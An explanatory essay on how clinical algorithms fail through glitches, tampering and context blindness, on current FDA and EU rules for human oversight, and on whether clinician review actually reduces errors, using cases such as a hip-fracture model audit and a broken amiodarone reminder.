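# Glitches, malware and context blindness in clinical algorithms, and the case for a human in the loop

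## Clinical algorithms and the people who check them

A clinical algorithm is software that turns patient data into a diagnosis, a risk score, an alert or a recommendation. Some follow hand-written rules, while others use models trained on past cases. Hospitals use them to read scans, warn of dangerous prescriptions, identify patients who are getting worse and, more recently, draft notes and answer questions in ordinary language.

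Clinical algorithms can go wrong in several ways. A glitch is a defect in code, configuration or a data connection that makes a system depart from its specification. Malware is software that someone places in a system to disrupt it, steal from it or alter what it does. An attacker may also tamper directly with an algorithm's input data, training or output. Context blindness occurs when an otherwise working system fails to use a fact about the patient or setting that changes the right decision. A common response to all these problems is that a clinician should check the output before anyone acts on it. Whether this is a good response depends heavily on the kind of software and on what the clinician can see.

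### Four kinds of algorithm

The simplest kind of clinical algorithm is the rule-based alert. Someone writes a condition and a response. For example, if the record lists a penicillin allergy and a doctor orders amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, the software shows a warning. Anyone who can read the rule can see why the warning appeared.

A risk formula combines a few measurements into one number, usually a probability. Statisticians decide how much each measurement counts by fitting the formula to the records of past patients. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026), two officials of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), give the example of software that predicts cardiovascular events such as heart attacks from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and level of BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. A clinician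 can redo the calculation by hand for the simpler formulas.

A trained classifier sorts images or signals into categories, such as CT scans with or without a nodule, or electrocardiograms (ECGs) with a normal or abnormal rhythm. Developers give a model many labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and often nobody can work out what it is afterwards.

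Language models, the newest of the four in clinical use, produce text. Developers train them on very large collections of writing, and hospitals can use them to summarise records, draft referral letters or suggest diagnoses when a doctor asks. Their output has no fixed form, and a false statement can read as smoothly as a true one.

These differences affect how hard an algorithm is to check. A clinician can check a rule by reading it, but checking an image classifier means reading the image and so repeating the work. A summary of a long record is harder still to check, because only someone who has read the record can tell what the summary left out.

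### From patient data to decision

Some hospitals, for example, use software to look for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because delaying treatment is dangerous. A nurse takes the patient's temperature, pulse and blood pressure, and the laboratory reports a white cell count. Those values travel through one or more data connections into the electronic record. The algorithm reads the record regularly, perhaps every hour, and calculates a score. If the score passes a threshold the hospital chose in advance, an alert appears on a clinician's screen. The clinician examines the patient or opens the chart, then orders antibiotics or dismisses the alert.

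People can step in at almost every point along this path. The nurse may notice a mistyped temperature. The committee that chose the threshold can move it. A pharmacist may query the antibiotic order but may not see the score behind it. Only the clinician who answers the alert can check this particular output before it affects this patient. If the score stays below the threshold, no alert appears for anyone to answer.

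Three measures describe how often such an alert is right. In an invented but plausible example, the software scores 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the algorithm flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. A clinician who responds to alerts from this fairly accurate algorithm will therefore see more than two false alarms for every real case.

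Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. If the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used on a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, it flags 8 patients who have it and 99 patients who don't, so about one alert in 13 is right. Changing the threshold does not remove the problem. The law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that a classifier tuned to catch more true cases will typically raise more false alarms.

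### In the loop, on the loop, and afterwards

A human in the loop is a person who must review an individual output before it affects the patient. The clinician who answers the sepsis alert is in the loop only if treatment cannot start without their decision. A person on the loop monitors many cases at once and steps in when something looks wrong. This might be a nurse in a control room watching forty patients' scores, or an engineer who follows the daily count of alerts. Other people review outputs afterwards, comparing a month of them with what happened to the patients.

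Each of them sees different errors. In the example above, the algorithm raises 95 false alarms and misses 10 cases. The clinician in the loop sees all the false alarms but none of the missed cases, unless something else draws attention to those patients. The engineer sees no individual errors but would notice if the daily number of alerts dropped from 135 to zero, as it might when a data connection breaks. The later reviewer can find the 10 missed cases because the diagnoses are in the record by then, which is too late for those patients but helps future ones.

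Crootof and colleagues use "human in the loop" more broadly, for anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm. Their definition includes the doctor who chooses whether to consult a diagnostic tool, some people whom others would place "on the loop", and even people with no real power to change anything. They adopted this definition because it reflects how lawmakers tend to think, but they consider it misleading. The people who design a system, select its training data or evaluate its results also shape each decision, and a regulator who looks only at the last person in the chain will overlook them.

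### What the person is there to do

The same article lists nine roles that a person in the loop might fill, and one person often fills several. The corrective role, which is to make the results more accurate, comes up most in medicine. Crootof and colleagues divide it into three kinds.

Error correction means catching outputs that are factually wrong. A cautionary example comes from outside medicine. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of its determinations were wrong, compared with 44% in cases that a person had reviewed. The gap suggests that reviewers helped, although the cases they saw may have differed from the rest, and a 44% error rate is weak support for relying on review.

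Situational correction is needed when an output that would be right for most people is wrong for a particular patient. A program that calculates the risk of a treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available if needed. That assumption fails for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood and for everyone in a clinic that has none. A physician who knows this can adjust for it. The remaining task, bias correction, deals with outputs that may fit the training data well but reproduce a systematic unfairness in it.

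In the resilience role, by contrast, the person takes over when the automation breaks down, as a pilot does when an autopilot fails.

Context blindness calls for situational correction, as in the transfusion example. Glitches and malware can each call for error correction or resilience. If a glitch produces a wrong score, the checker has to correct it. If the glitch takes the software down, the clinician provides resilience by carrying on without it. Resilience is also needed when malware locks a hospital out of its computers, while tampering that alters a scan calls for error correction, which is harder because the attacker may have made the result look normal.

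What the person needs depends on their role. Crootof and colleagues observe that someone who is there to correct errors must have the power to change the result. They also need evidence other than the output. Situational correction requires knowledge of the patient and the place, and resilience requires staff who can still do the job without the algorithm.

The other seven roles have less to do with accuracy. A person may give reasons for a decision that the software cannot explain (the justificatory role). Some people want a human involved because they believe that leaving a weighty decision about someone to a machine treats that person as an object (the dignitary role). Someone also has to answer for the outcome (the accountability role). That is fair to the physician if they had the information, authority and time to decide. If not, the physician becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call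 a "liability sponge", taking the blame for failures that others could have prevented.

The remaining four roles serve more modest or more cynical purposes. A "stand-in" is there to signal that somebody has done something about the risk. A person in a friction role deliberately slows the process. A person in an interface role might translate a patient's vague account of symptoms into terms the software accepts. A "warm body" is there to preserve a job. Crootof and colleagues add a warning, particularly relevant to medicine, that professionals can easily present an interest in keeping their own jobs as a need for error correction, and that protecting doctors' work is no gain if those doctors injure more patients.

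Regulators seldom specify which of these jobs they mean. Salloch and Eriksen (2024), in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, complain that "human in the loop" has become a legal slogan while the task remains unclear. They write that regulators often seem to assume that adding a person to a machine will combine the strengths of both. The person's job also varies with the software. Following earlier work by Braun and colleagues, they distinguish conventional decision support, which gives the physician a statement to consider, from integrative systems, which gather the patient's data themselves and write to the record. Fully automated systems go further and take over part of the authority to decide. When physicians no longer enter the data, they have one fewer chance to notice a wrong value.

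Salloch and Eriksen also ask which human belongs in the loop. Most guidance has the clinician in mind, but they would treat patients as "fellow workers" in interpreting an output, an idea they take from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant. Their argument is about respect and sound reasoning. It also has a practical side, since patients often know facts about their lives that an algorithm lacks.

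### What the law requires in late 2026

The main American and European rules focus more on whether a person *could* review an output than on whether anyone does. International guidance is even more general. According to *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health*, a summary on the law and life sciences site BioDiritto, the World Health Organization (WHO) holds that health professionals must keep meaningful oversight of clinical decisions that AI supports. WHO guidance does not bind hospitals or manufacturers.

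In the United States the possibility of human review helps to decide which software escapes regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The current interpretation, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026 and replaces a version issued on 6 January. It is guidance and has no binding force, although the four conditions it explains are in the statute:

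1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an ECG trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives that professional recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

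According to Faruq and Deoras, FDA recommends for the fourth condition that the software or its labelling state the intended use and the data it needs, and describe in plain language how developers built and validated the algorithm. The output should also give what is known and unknown about the particular patient. FDA considers that people rely more on a machine's suggestion when they are pressed for time (automation bias), so software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition. Software that gives one specific answer instead of a list of options strictly fails the third condition, but FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

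The heart-risk formula described earlier escapes enforcement, but the same formula is a regulated device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The sepsis alert is also a regulated device, and so are image classifiers, even if a radiologist carefully reviews their output. The rules for language models are less certain. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the 6 January text, notes that FDA did not directly address how it will regulate chatbots for clinicians. The guidance also does not cover the requirements for software that counts as a device, so it does not require human review of the sepsis alert, where a careful check is hardest to fit in.

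European law comes closer to requiring a person. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation already restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and rest solely on automated processing. The AI Act adds a duty of design. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, providers must build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An AI medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. The people who oversee it must be able to:

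- understand its limits and detect anomalies;
- interpret its output and stay aware of the pull towards over-reliance;
- disregard or reverse an output, or stop the system.

The amount of oversight the article requires depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, is the only use for which it requires people, normally two, to confirm each result before anyone acts on it. A hospital might therefore satisfy the article with someone on the loop. Crootof and colleagues, writing about the 2021 draft, inferred from its stated aims that the overseer was there partly to correct errors and partly to protect dignity.

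The EU AI Act's rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, do not apply until 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2027, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new date. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Most systems on the market by the 2028 date will come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

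The rules may still change before the 2028 date. In December 2025 the Commission proposed to limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices, so that a single set of rules would cover them. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, says that several member states support the idea, while some want more specific AI requirements written into the device rules. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

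## The argument from algorithm failure to human checking

These rules leave open whether a clinician's review does any good. The usual reason for expecting it to help starts from the ways in which algorithms fail. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Clinical algorithms fail through glitches, through malware or tampering, and through context blindness.
2. Some of these failures escape the tests that developers and hospitals run before use.
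3. Clinicians have evidence that the algorithm lacks.
4. Clinicians can tell when the algorithm is wrong.
5. Their corrections outweigh the errors they add, and no other safeguard does better.

If all five premises are true, a clinician should review each output before it affects the patient. An incident in which faulty software harmed someone supports premise 1, and also premise 2 if the software had passed its tests. It is not evidence that a clinician would have noticed the fault, and even a long list of such incidents does not support the last three premises.

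### What would refute each premise

A few well-documented cases of each kind are enough to establish Premise 1. To refute it usefully, someone would have to show from many hospitals' fault records that these failures are too rare to matter. Even a low count would be weak evidence, because a silent failure (one with no error message and normal-looking output) may never be recorded.

Premise 2 would fail if an affordable test would have caught every fault that hospitals discovered during use, because the remedy would then be to run the test. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons to expect that such tests would miss some faults in trained models. These models tend to learn accidental patterns in their training data, often do worse in new settings, and come with few reliable explanations of their outputs. Their errors are therefore hard to predict,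 and developers may miss some unless they look for them.

Premise 3 is plausible when the doctor can examine the patient in person. *Percentages and reasons* (Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler, 2024) lists things a doctor can learn this way that the software never receives, such as body odour, skin and eye colour, agitation, or how the abdomen feels when pressed. The premise is weaker when doctor and algorithm look at the same image, and it fails when the doctor has no other information. The paper mentions a program in development that detects blood flow where a surgeon has joined two pieces of tissue. Without it, the surgeon can only check the stitches. An attacker can also remove the doctor's advantage by altering a scan on which both doctor and algorithm rely.

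Researchers can test premise 4 directly by giving clinicians a mixture of right and wrong outputs and counting how many of each they change. If clinicians change both at about the same rate, any extra evidence they have is not helping them find the errors.

Premise 5 makes two claims. To test the first, a study has to compare the algorithm alone with the algorithm plus a clinician on the same cases. A trial that compares doctors with and without the algorithm cannot settle it, because it shows only whether the software helps the doctors. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that a human in the loop makes people more willing to adopt AI but may lower its accuracy. The second claim would fail if another safeguard, such as engineers who monitor the system, prevented more harm for the same effort. The law professor Nicholson Price is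 among those who doubt that a clinician's check is the best protection available.

### When checking reduces errors

A yes-or-no diagnosis, such as fracture or no fracture, shows how premises 4 and 5 fit together. Let *e* be the algorithm's error rate. Let the catch rate, *c*, be the share of its wrong outputs that the clinician corrects, and let the false override rate, *v*, be the share of its right outputs that the clinician changes to wrong ones.

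Out of all cases, the algorithm gets a share *e* wrong, and the clinician leaves 1 − *c* of those as they are. The algorithm gets the remaining 1 − *e* right, and the clinician spoils a share *v* of those. The error rate after checking is therefore

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*v*

Without checking it is simply *e*. Checking therefore reduces errors only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*v*

The left side is the number of correct overrides and the right side is the number of incorrect ones, so the condition is that more than half of the clinician's overrides must be correct.

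Suppose the clinician catches 40% of wrong outputs and wrongly overrides 2% of correct ones. These figures are illustrative. Real catch rates come from experiments and vary with the task.

| Algorithm's error rate | Errors left in place | Errors added | Error rate after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 30.0% | 1.0% | 31.0% |

A clinician who spoils only one right output in fifty more than doubles the errors of an algorithm that is wrong 1% of the time. In 1,000 cases, the clinician corrects 4 of the 10 wrong outputs but spoils about 20 of the 990 right ones. If the algorithm is wrong 5% of the time, checking barely changes the number of errors. Checking breaks even at an error rate of *v*/(*c* + *v*), or about 4.8%, where *c* is the share of wrong outputs the clinician corrects and *v* is the share of right outputs the clinician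 spoils.

Glitches and tampering can make a usually reliable algorithm very unreliable for a time, and the 50% row represents such a period. If the error rate is normally 1% and rises to 50% during faults, checking adds about 16 errors per 1,000 cases in normal periods and removes 190 per 1,000 during faults. Checking therefore reduces total errors once more than about 7.7% of cases fall in fault periods, which is about four weeks a year for a hospital with a steady flow of patients.

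Four weeks is a long time for a fault of that size to last, because clinicians who see that half the outputs are wrong will probably report it. The repair then also protects patients those clinicians never see. The formula leaves out this benefit, which may be larger than the direct one, but it depends on somebody noticing that the outputs are wrong.

### What changes when the assumptions go

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error the clinician removes would have done *k* times as much harm as one the clinician adds, the condition becomes *kec* > (1 − *e*)*v*. With the illustrative rates and an algorithm that is wrong 1% of the time, checking reduces total harm if *k* is about five or more. That might be realistic if most of the removed errors are missed fractures and most of the added ones are unnecessary scans.

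The weighting can also weaken the case for checking. In the invented sepsis example, a clinician who answers the alerts at the same rates dismisses 38 of the 95 false alarms and an average of 0.8 correct alerts. Total errors fall from 105 to about 68, but missed patients rise slightly. The check is worth having only if missing one patient with sepsis does less harm than nearly 50 false alarms.

The rates *c* and *v* are unlikely to stay constant either. A crude fault that gives every patient the same score is easy to notice. If the catch rate rises to 80% during such faults, checking is worthwhile once 3.9% of cases fall in fault periods. If the fault is silent and the catch rate drops to 10%, the threshold is 28%. Long periods without errors may also lower the catch rate, since clinicians who have rarely seen the software fail have less reason to check carefully. After a fault is repaired,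 the false override rate may rise because clinicians still distrust the system. If *c* equals *v*, the clinician is as likely to override a correct output as a wrong one, and checking helps only if the algorithm is wrong more than half the time.

Many clinical decisions have more than two possible answers, so changing a wrong answer does not always produce a right one, as it would with only two. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. A program recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to give nothing and watch closely. The guidelines allow either, and the doctor might also settle on a short course of treatment, which neither had first proposed. It is hard to say which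 answer is the error here, so *e*, *c* and *v* have no clear values.

The formula also assumes that the clinician can replace an output. Chiodo and colleagues call this arrangement endpoint action, because the machine does some work and the person finishes it. In what they call trivial monitoring, the person can only let the process run or stop it. Stopping a wrong diagnosis prevents one error but leaves the patient without a diagnosis. When person and machine go back and forth, as a doctor might with a language model, there may be no single output to check. Chiodo and colleagues think this last arrangement gives people the most chances to spot a problem but makes the result harder to predict and explain.

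They also care more about preventing harm than about average performance, and a hospital could reasonably do the same. It might accept a few extra errors each week to guard against one very bad month. Checking also takes clinicians' time, which the formula leaves out too.

### When a doctor and an opaque algorithm disagree

The formula shows that clinicians must override selectively. In 2020, Thomas Grote, a philosopher, and Philipp Berens asked whether clinicians have a rational way to do this. In their example, a dermatologist and a skin-cancer classifier reach different diagnoses with similar confidence. Philosophers call a conflict between two equally competent judges peer disagreement. Two dermatologists could show each other what they had seen, and one might change their mind, but an opaque classifier, often called a black box, gives a diagnosis without reasons the doctor can examine.

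Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, quotes the practical question of whether the dermatologist should get a superior out of bed for another opinion, or whether the superior would be right to be angry because the algorithm had already given a clear answer. Grote and Berens conclude that "very little" can resolve the disagreement "on epistemic grounds", meaning by weighing the evidence. They do suggest that deferring to the algorithm would seem reasonable, because its developers probably trained and validated it on several experts' opinions. But a doctor who defers may have to answer for a diagnosis they could not evaluate.

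Better algorithms do not remove the difficulty. Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that an algorithm can outperform a physician only by sometimes contradicting them. Physicians find those outputs the hardest to use.

Herrmann and colleagues analyse the conflict using the philosopher Thomas Kelly's distinction between first-order and higher-order evidence. First-order evidence bears directly on the question, as when someone sees that it is raining. Higher-order evidence is evidence that other evidence exists, as when a friend says that it rained. A dermatologist who examines a mole has first-order evidence, while a classifier's verdict of "melanoma" is higher-order evidence, supported only by the classifier's past success rate.

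Whether this creates a problem depends on how accurate the algorithm is. If it is always right, the doctor should follow it. If it is right less often than the doctor, both kinds of evidence favour the doctor's own view. If the two are equally accurate, their track records give no reason to prefer either diagnosis, and the doctor may keep their own after looking again. The hard case is a fallible algorithm that is still more accurate than the doctor, and greater accuracy is the usual reason for buying one.

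Herrmann and colleagues imagine an algorithm that is right in 95% of cases and a doctor who is right in 85%. If their errors on a yes-or-no diagnosis are independent, they disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the algorithm is right in 77% of those disagreements. The error rate therefore rises from 5% to 15% if the doctor always overrules the algorithm, and stays at 5% if the doctor always defers to it. To lower it, the doctor must recognise at least some of the 23% of disagreements in which the algorithm is wrong.

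An overall success rate is the same for every patient, so the doctor needs a reason to trust or distrust it in a particular case. When judging their own reliability, doctors know whether they are tired, whether the scanner is unfamiliar, and whether the case looks like one from a textbook. They know much less about the algorithm. They have not seen its training data, so they usually cannot tell whether this patient differs from the patients in it.

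A doctor sometimes has a decisive reason to override an algorithm. If the diagnosis depends on something the doctor learned by examining the patient, and the doctor knows the algorithm never received it, they can set the output aside however accurate the algorithm is on average. Context blindness often gives doctors such a reason. A glitch may too, if the doctor can see that a laboratory value on the screen is impossible. But the doctor has no such reason when a glitch shifts a score without any visible sign, or when an altered scan looks normal.

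### Strange errors

Doctors and algorithms also tend to make different mistakes. In an example that Herrmann and colleagues borrow from Charles Rathkopf and Bert Heinrichs, an image classifier labelled a dragonfly as a manhole cover with a probability of 99%. Anyone looking at the picture would have found it easy to classify and would never have guessed that answer. Herrmann and colleagues call such mistakes "strange errors".

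Herrmann and colleagues argue that doctors usually cannot tell when a case is easy for them but hard for the algorithm. If they could, they would trust their own judgment in such cases, and the algorithm's strange errors would cause little trouble. Without that knowledge, they cannot put the algorithm's success rate in context as they can their own. This makes the doctor's position worse than Grote and Berens supposed.

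Some causes of failure are invisible as well as surprising. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. In one well-known case, researchers added faint noise to a picture of a panda and the model labelled it a gibbon. A different camera or contrast medium can have a similar effect by accident. Doctors generally cope well with such changes, so they may not realise that the algorithm has trouble with them.

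### The hip-fracture audit

A model that detects hip fractures on X-rays shows both the strength and the oddity of such software. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues trained it on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022), they tested it against five radiologists on 200 hips with fractures and 200 without.

The model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for the radiologists. For the model, the AUC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fractured hip a higher score than a randomly chosen intact one. At its chosen threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 99.5%, each higher than any radiologist's.

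The comparison somewhat understated the radiologists' performance because it counted "likely fracture, needs further imaging" as if the reader had found no fracture. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues counted both definite and uncertain answers as fractures, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985. The readers also had no clinical information from the referral, so they lacked much of the extra evidence on which premise 3 relies. The comparison is a fair test of reading images but provides little evidence about diagnosing patients.

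Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then audited the model, looking for its worst mistakes as well as its average performance. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu and colleagues recommend exploratory error analysis, in which an expert looks for patterns in the errors. The model was wrong on 10 of the 400 images, or 2.5%. A radiologist noticed that unusual-looking bones came up disproportionately often among the errors. The team found six such images in the test set, showing Paget's disease (which distorts bone) or a badly deformed femoral head, and the model was wrong on three of them.

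The model also missed a fracture in which the broken parts had moved well out of place, which a doctor would normally find easy to spot. This error could not have been predicted from the other results, since the model's AUC for moderately and severely displaced fractures was 1.000, better than the radiologists'. Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the output, suggested a possible cause. The model seemed to rely on a smooth curve along the inner side of the hip, and the displaced pieces happened to form a similar curve. The team acknowledge that a single error cannot establish this.

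The model also had trouble with 81 images from Stanford in California. The AUC was still 0.980, but at the original threshold sensitivity fell to 75.0%, so the model missed a quarter of the fractures. It still ranked the images well, but its scores had shifted. A much lower threshold brought sensitivity back to 97.4%, with a specificity of 87.8%. A hospital that looked only at the AUC would have had no reason to change the threshold.

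These results support premise 2 for ordinary testing, since none of these problems were visible in the headline figures. They also show that better testing can find some of them before any patient is at risk, leaving fewer for a clinician to catch.

The audit gives radiologists a reason to distrust the model in a particular case, which Herrmann and colleagues say radiologists lack. Paget's disease is visible on the same X-ray. In the Adelaide emergency department, where 14% of the hips had a fracture, the model's sensitivity and specificity imply an error rate of about 1.5%. The illustrative clinician would raise that to about 2.9% by checking everything. Among abnormal bones, where the model was wrong half the time, the same clinician would cut the error rate to 31%. It might therefore be better to check those cases closely and interfere less with the rest, although six images are very few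 to base a policy on. This approach would not have helped with the displaced fracture, because the radiologist would have had no reason to single it out beforehand.

### Can people predict a machine's errors?

Experiments have challenged the claim that strange errors are unpredictable. Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone (2019), and later Makaela Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023), found that ordinary people could predict some of the mistakes that image classifiers make. If doctors could do the same for clinical algorithms, they would know when to be suspicious of the output.

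Herrmann and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this skill carries over to medicine. The experiments mixed close-ups with ordinary views, and black-and-white images with colour ones. People can easily guess that an algorithm might misclassify an odd picture, such as a black-and-white close-up of bubbles in coffee foam, but differences between two scanners are harder to see. Many medical algorithms also output only a yes or a no, and neither looks bizarre in the way that "manhole cover" does.

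Their most serious objection is that the participants already knew what the pictures showed, so they were certain of the right answer when they judged the machine. A doctor often uses an algorithm because the diagnosis is uncertain, and then has to assess the patient and the machine at the same time.

This objection is strong for difficult cases and weaker for easy ones. A radiologist who looks at the X-ray and trusts what they see can catch a badly displaced fracture that a model missed, even if they did not predict the miss. Strange errors in easy cases may therefore be among the more noticeable, provided that the radiologist reads the image carefully and does not start from the algorithm's answer. Herrmann and colleagues' argument is strongest when the doctor is unsure, since an error then looks much like a correct output that the doctor failed to anticipate.

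### Would explanations help?

One response is to build algorithms that explain their outputs, but Herrmann and colleagues doubt that current methods can do what the doctor needs. Suppose that a heat map highlights tissue far from a suspected tumour. This may be a strange error, as in one study where a skin-cancer model responded to the marks that doctors had drawn around a mole. But it may also be a real sign of disease that nobody has described before, which is something people hope these models will find. The map shows where the relevant data are but not why they matter. Similar images from the training data might reveal a pattern, but working out whether it is more than chance would take a research project, which is not the job of the doctor treating the patient.

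The philosopher Alex John London questions whether doctors need explanations at all. Doctors prescribed aspirin for many years with little idea of how it worked, and lithium is still poorly understood. On this view, hospitals should ask for careful evidence that an algorithm is accurate and worry less about its reasoning. Experts often can't explain their judgments either. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* accepts that a specialist who recognises a lesion at a glance may be unable to say how, but holds that a colleague differs from a deployed model in diagnosis, partly because a colleague can be questioned and held accountable. Funer similarly argues that a patient can question a doctor about the grounds for a recommendation, including the values behind it.

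London's argument is a good reason to use an accurate black box, but it does much less to show that a doctor can check one. Doctors learn from a drug trial that lithium helps on average, and nobody asks them to identify the individual tablets that will fail. To check an algorithm, they have to identify individual failures of a similar kind. Grote's later position, in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), is that opacity is harmful insofar as it may stop a model from working in new settings or lead clinicians and machines to make worse decisions together.

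Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, argue that doctors would gain more from an account of the institution behind the software than from explanations of single outputs. They observe that engineers often create those explanations with a second model, which may also be unreliable, and that a clear explanation of a wrong answer can increase trust in it. The institutional account would cover how developers trained the software, what they wanted it to do, and how they look for failures over time. If doctors know that developers trained a skin-cancer model mainly on light skin, they have a reason to discount its result for a patient with dark skin. The hip-fracture audit provides the same sort of information, which helps with weaknesses that someone has already found.

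### Rules for settling a disagreement

A hospital that cannot make its algorithms transparent still needs a rule for when a clinician and an algorithm disagree. Pozzi and colleagues distinguish three such rules in the literature: defer to the algorithm, let the clinician overrule it, or ask another doctor. They place Grote and Berens among the supporters of a mild form of deference. The European AI Act and WHO guidance lean towards letting clinicians overrule the algorithm, though they don't specify when a clinician should do so. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, found that most authors expect physicians to keep their authority and responsibility.

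Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel defend the rule of asking a second doctor whenever the algorithm contradicts the first. The rule is appealing because two people can exchange reasons and share responsibility. But with the accuracies of 95% and 85% used above, and independent errors, nearly one case in five would need a second doctor. Pozzi and colleagues add that the patient with the clot in the lung may be unable to wait, and that the second doctor may simply recommend a third treatment. According to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, patients are not well placed to decide between the two sides either, because they often don't understand the clinical problem or the software well enough.

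Pozzi and colleagues reject all three as general rules, though each may suit particular cases. They think a conflict can be useful even when nobody resolves it in favour of one side, because it prompts the doctor to look again and perhaps revise the plan. Having two sources of judgment can therefore help even if the doctor doesn't know in advance which is wrong, provided the second look improves decisions more often than it worsens them. Pozzi and colleagues note that researchers seem to have paid little attention to patients harmed because a clinician overruled a correct output.

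Herrmann and colleagues conclude instead that if doctors lack the means to recognise an algorithm's errors, it is unfair to make them solely responsible for catching them. Manufacturers and hospitals should take on more of the responsibility, and how much should depend on the task. A radiologist can usually take time over an image or ask a colleague, but a heart surgeon whose software recommends a pattern of stitches during an operation has minutes to decide, and an explanation would help little.

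## Glitches: when the software departs from its specification

A glitch is a defect in code, configuration or a data connection that makes a system depart from its specification. The specification describes what the software is supposed to do, for example "warn the doctor if a patient with a penicillin allergy is about to receive a penicillin". An engineer can identify a glitch by comparing the software's behaviour with the specification, without knowing what happened to any patient.

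A model error differs from a glitch because the system is running as its developers built it. When the hip-fracture model missed a badly displaced fracture, its code had no fault. Dataset shift is a separate problem, in which the software stays the same but patients, equipment or practice change, as when a scanner upgrade alters the images.

User error can be hard to distinguish from a glitch. In *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a study of Australian law, Prictor (2022) distinguishes mistakes that a program's design encourages from mistakes in the program itself. Clinicians disable or ignore 49% to 96% of drug-interaction alerts, so they sometimes overlook a dangerous combination even though the alert worked. By contrast, a large Korean hospital installed software to stop excessive doses of high-risk drugs, but nine such orders still got through. Researchers found an error in the program,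 and after they corrected it, they saw no more orders above the limit.

### An alert that nobody altered

One case that tests the definition involves amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats. It often disturbs the thyroid gland, so Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston wants patients who take it to have a thyroid blood test every year. The hospital's records software reminded doctors when a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes how this reminder failed. The software identified amiodarone by an internal code, 40. In November 2009 the code changed to 7099 in another part of the system, and nobody updated the reminder.

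The reminder's own program had not changed, and it still met its specification if that was "find patients with drug code 40". But the hospital wanted a reminder about amiodarone, and used the code only to find the patients who took it. The case therefore counts as a glitch only if the specification describes the intended behaviour and the "system" includes the codes and other software on which the reminder depends. The defect was in the connection between the drug list and the rule.

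Only a label had changed, and the patients and the drug were the same, so this was not dataset shift. But a glitch and dataset shift can occur together. Wright, Ai and colleagues, in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, describe a laboratory that introduced a newer thyroid test and renamed the result from "TSH" to "TSH3". This caused a glitch in which an alert that looked for the old name recommended tests that patients had just had. If the new test also gave slightly different values for the same blood, a model trained on the old values would be affected by dataset shift as well.

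The definition is harder to apply to trained models, because developers usually promise a certain accuracy on a certain kind of image, not a correct answer every time. A fracture detector can therefore miss a fracture and still meet its specification. But it is a glitch if a faulty connection sends the detector the wrong patient's X-ray.

### How a failure stays silent

The amiodarone fault had no visible effect for a year. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code in their records, so their reminders continued. New patients had the new code, but their first reminder was not due for twelve months. After that, the number of reminders slowly fell as some earlier patients stopped taking the drug and new ones started.

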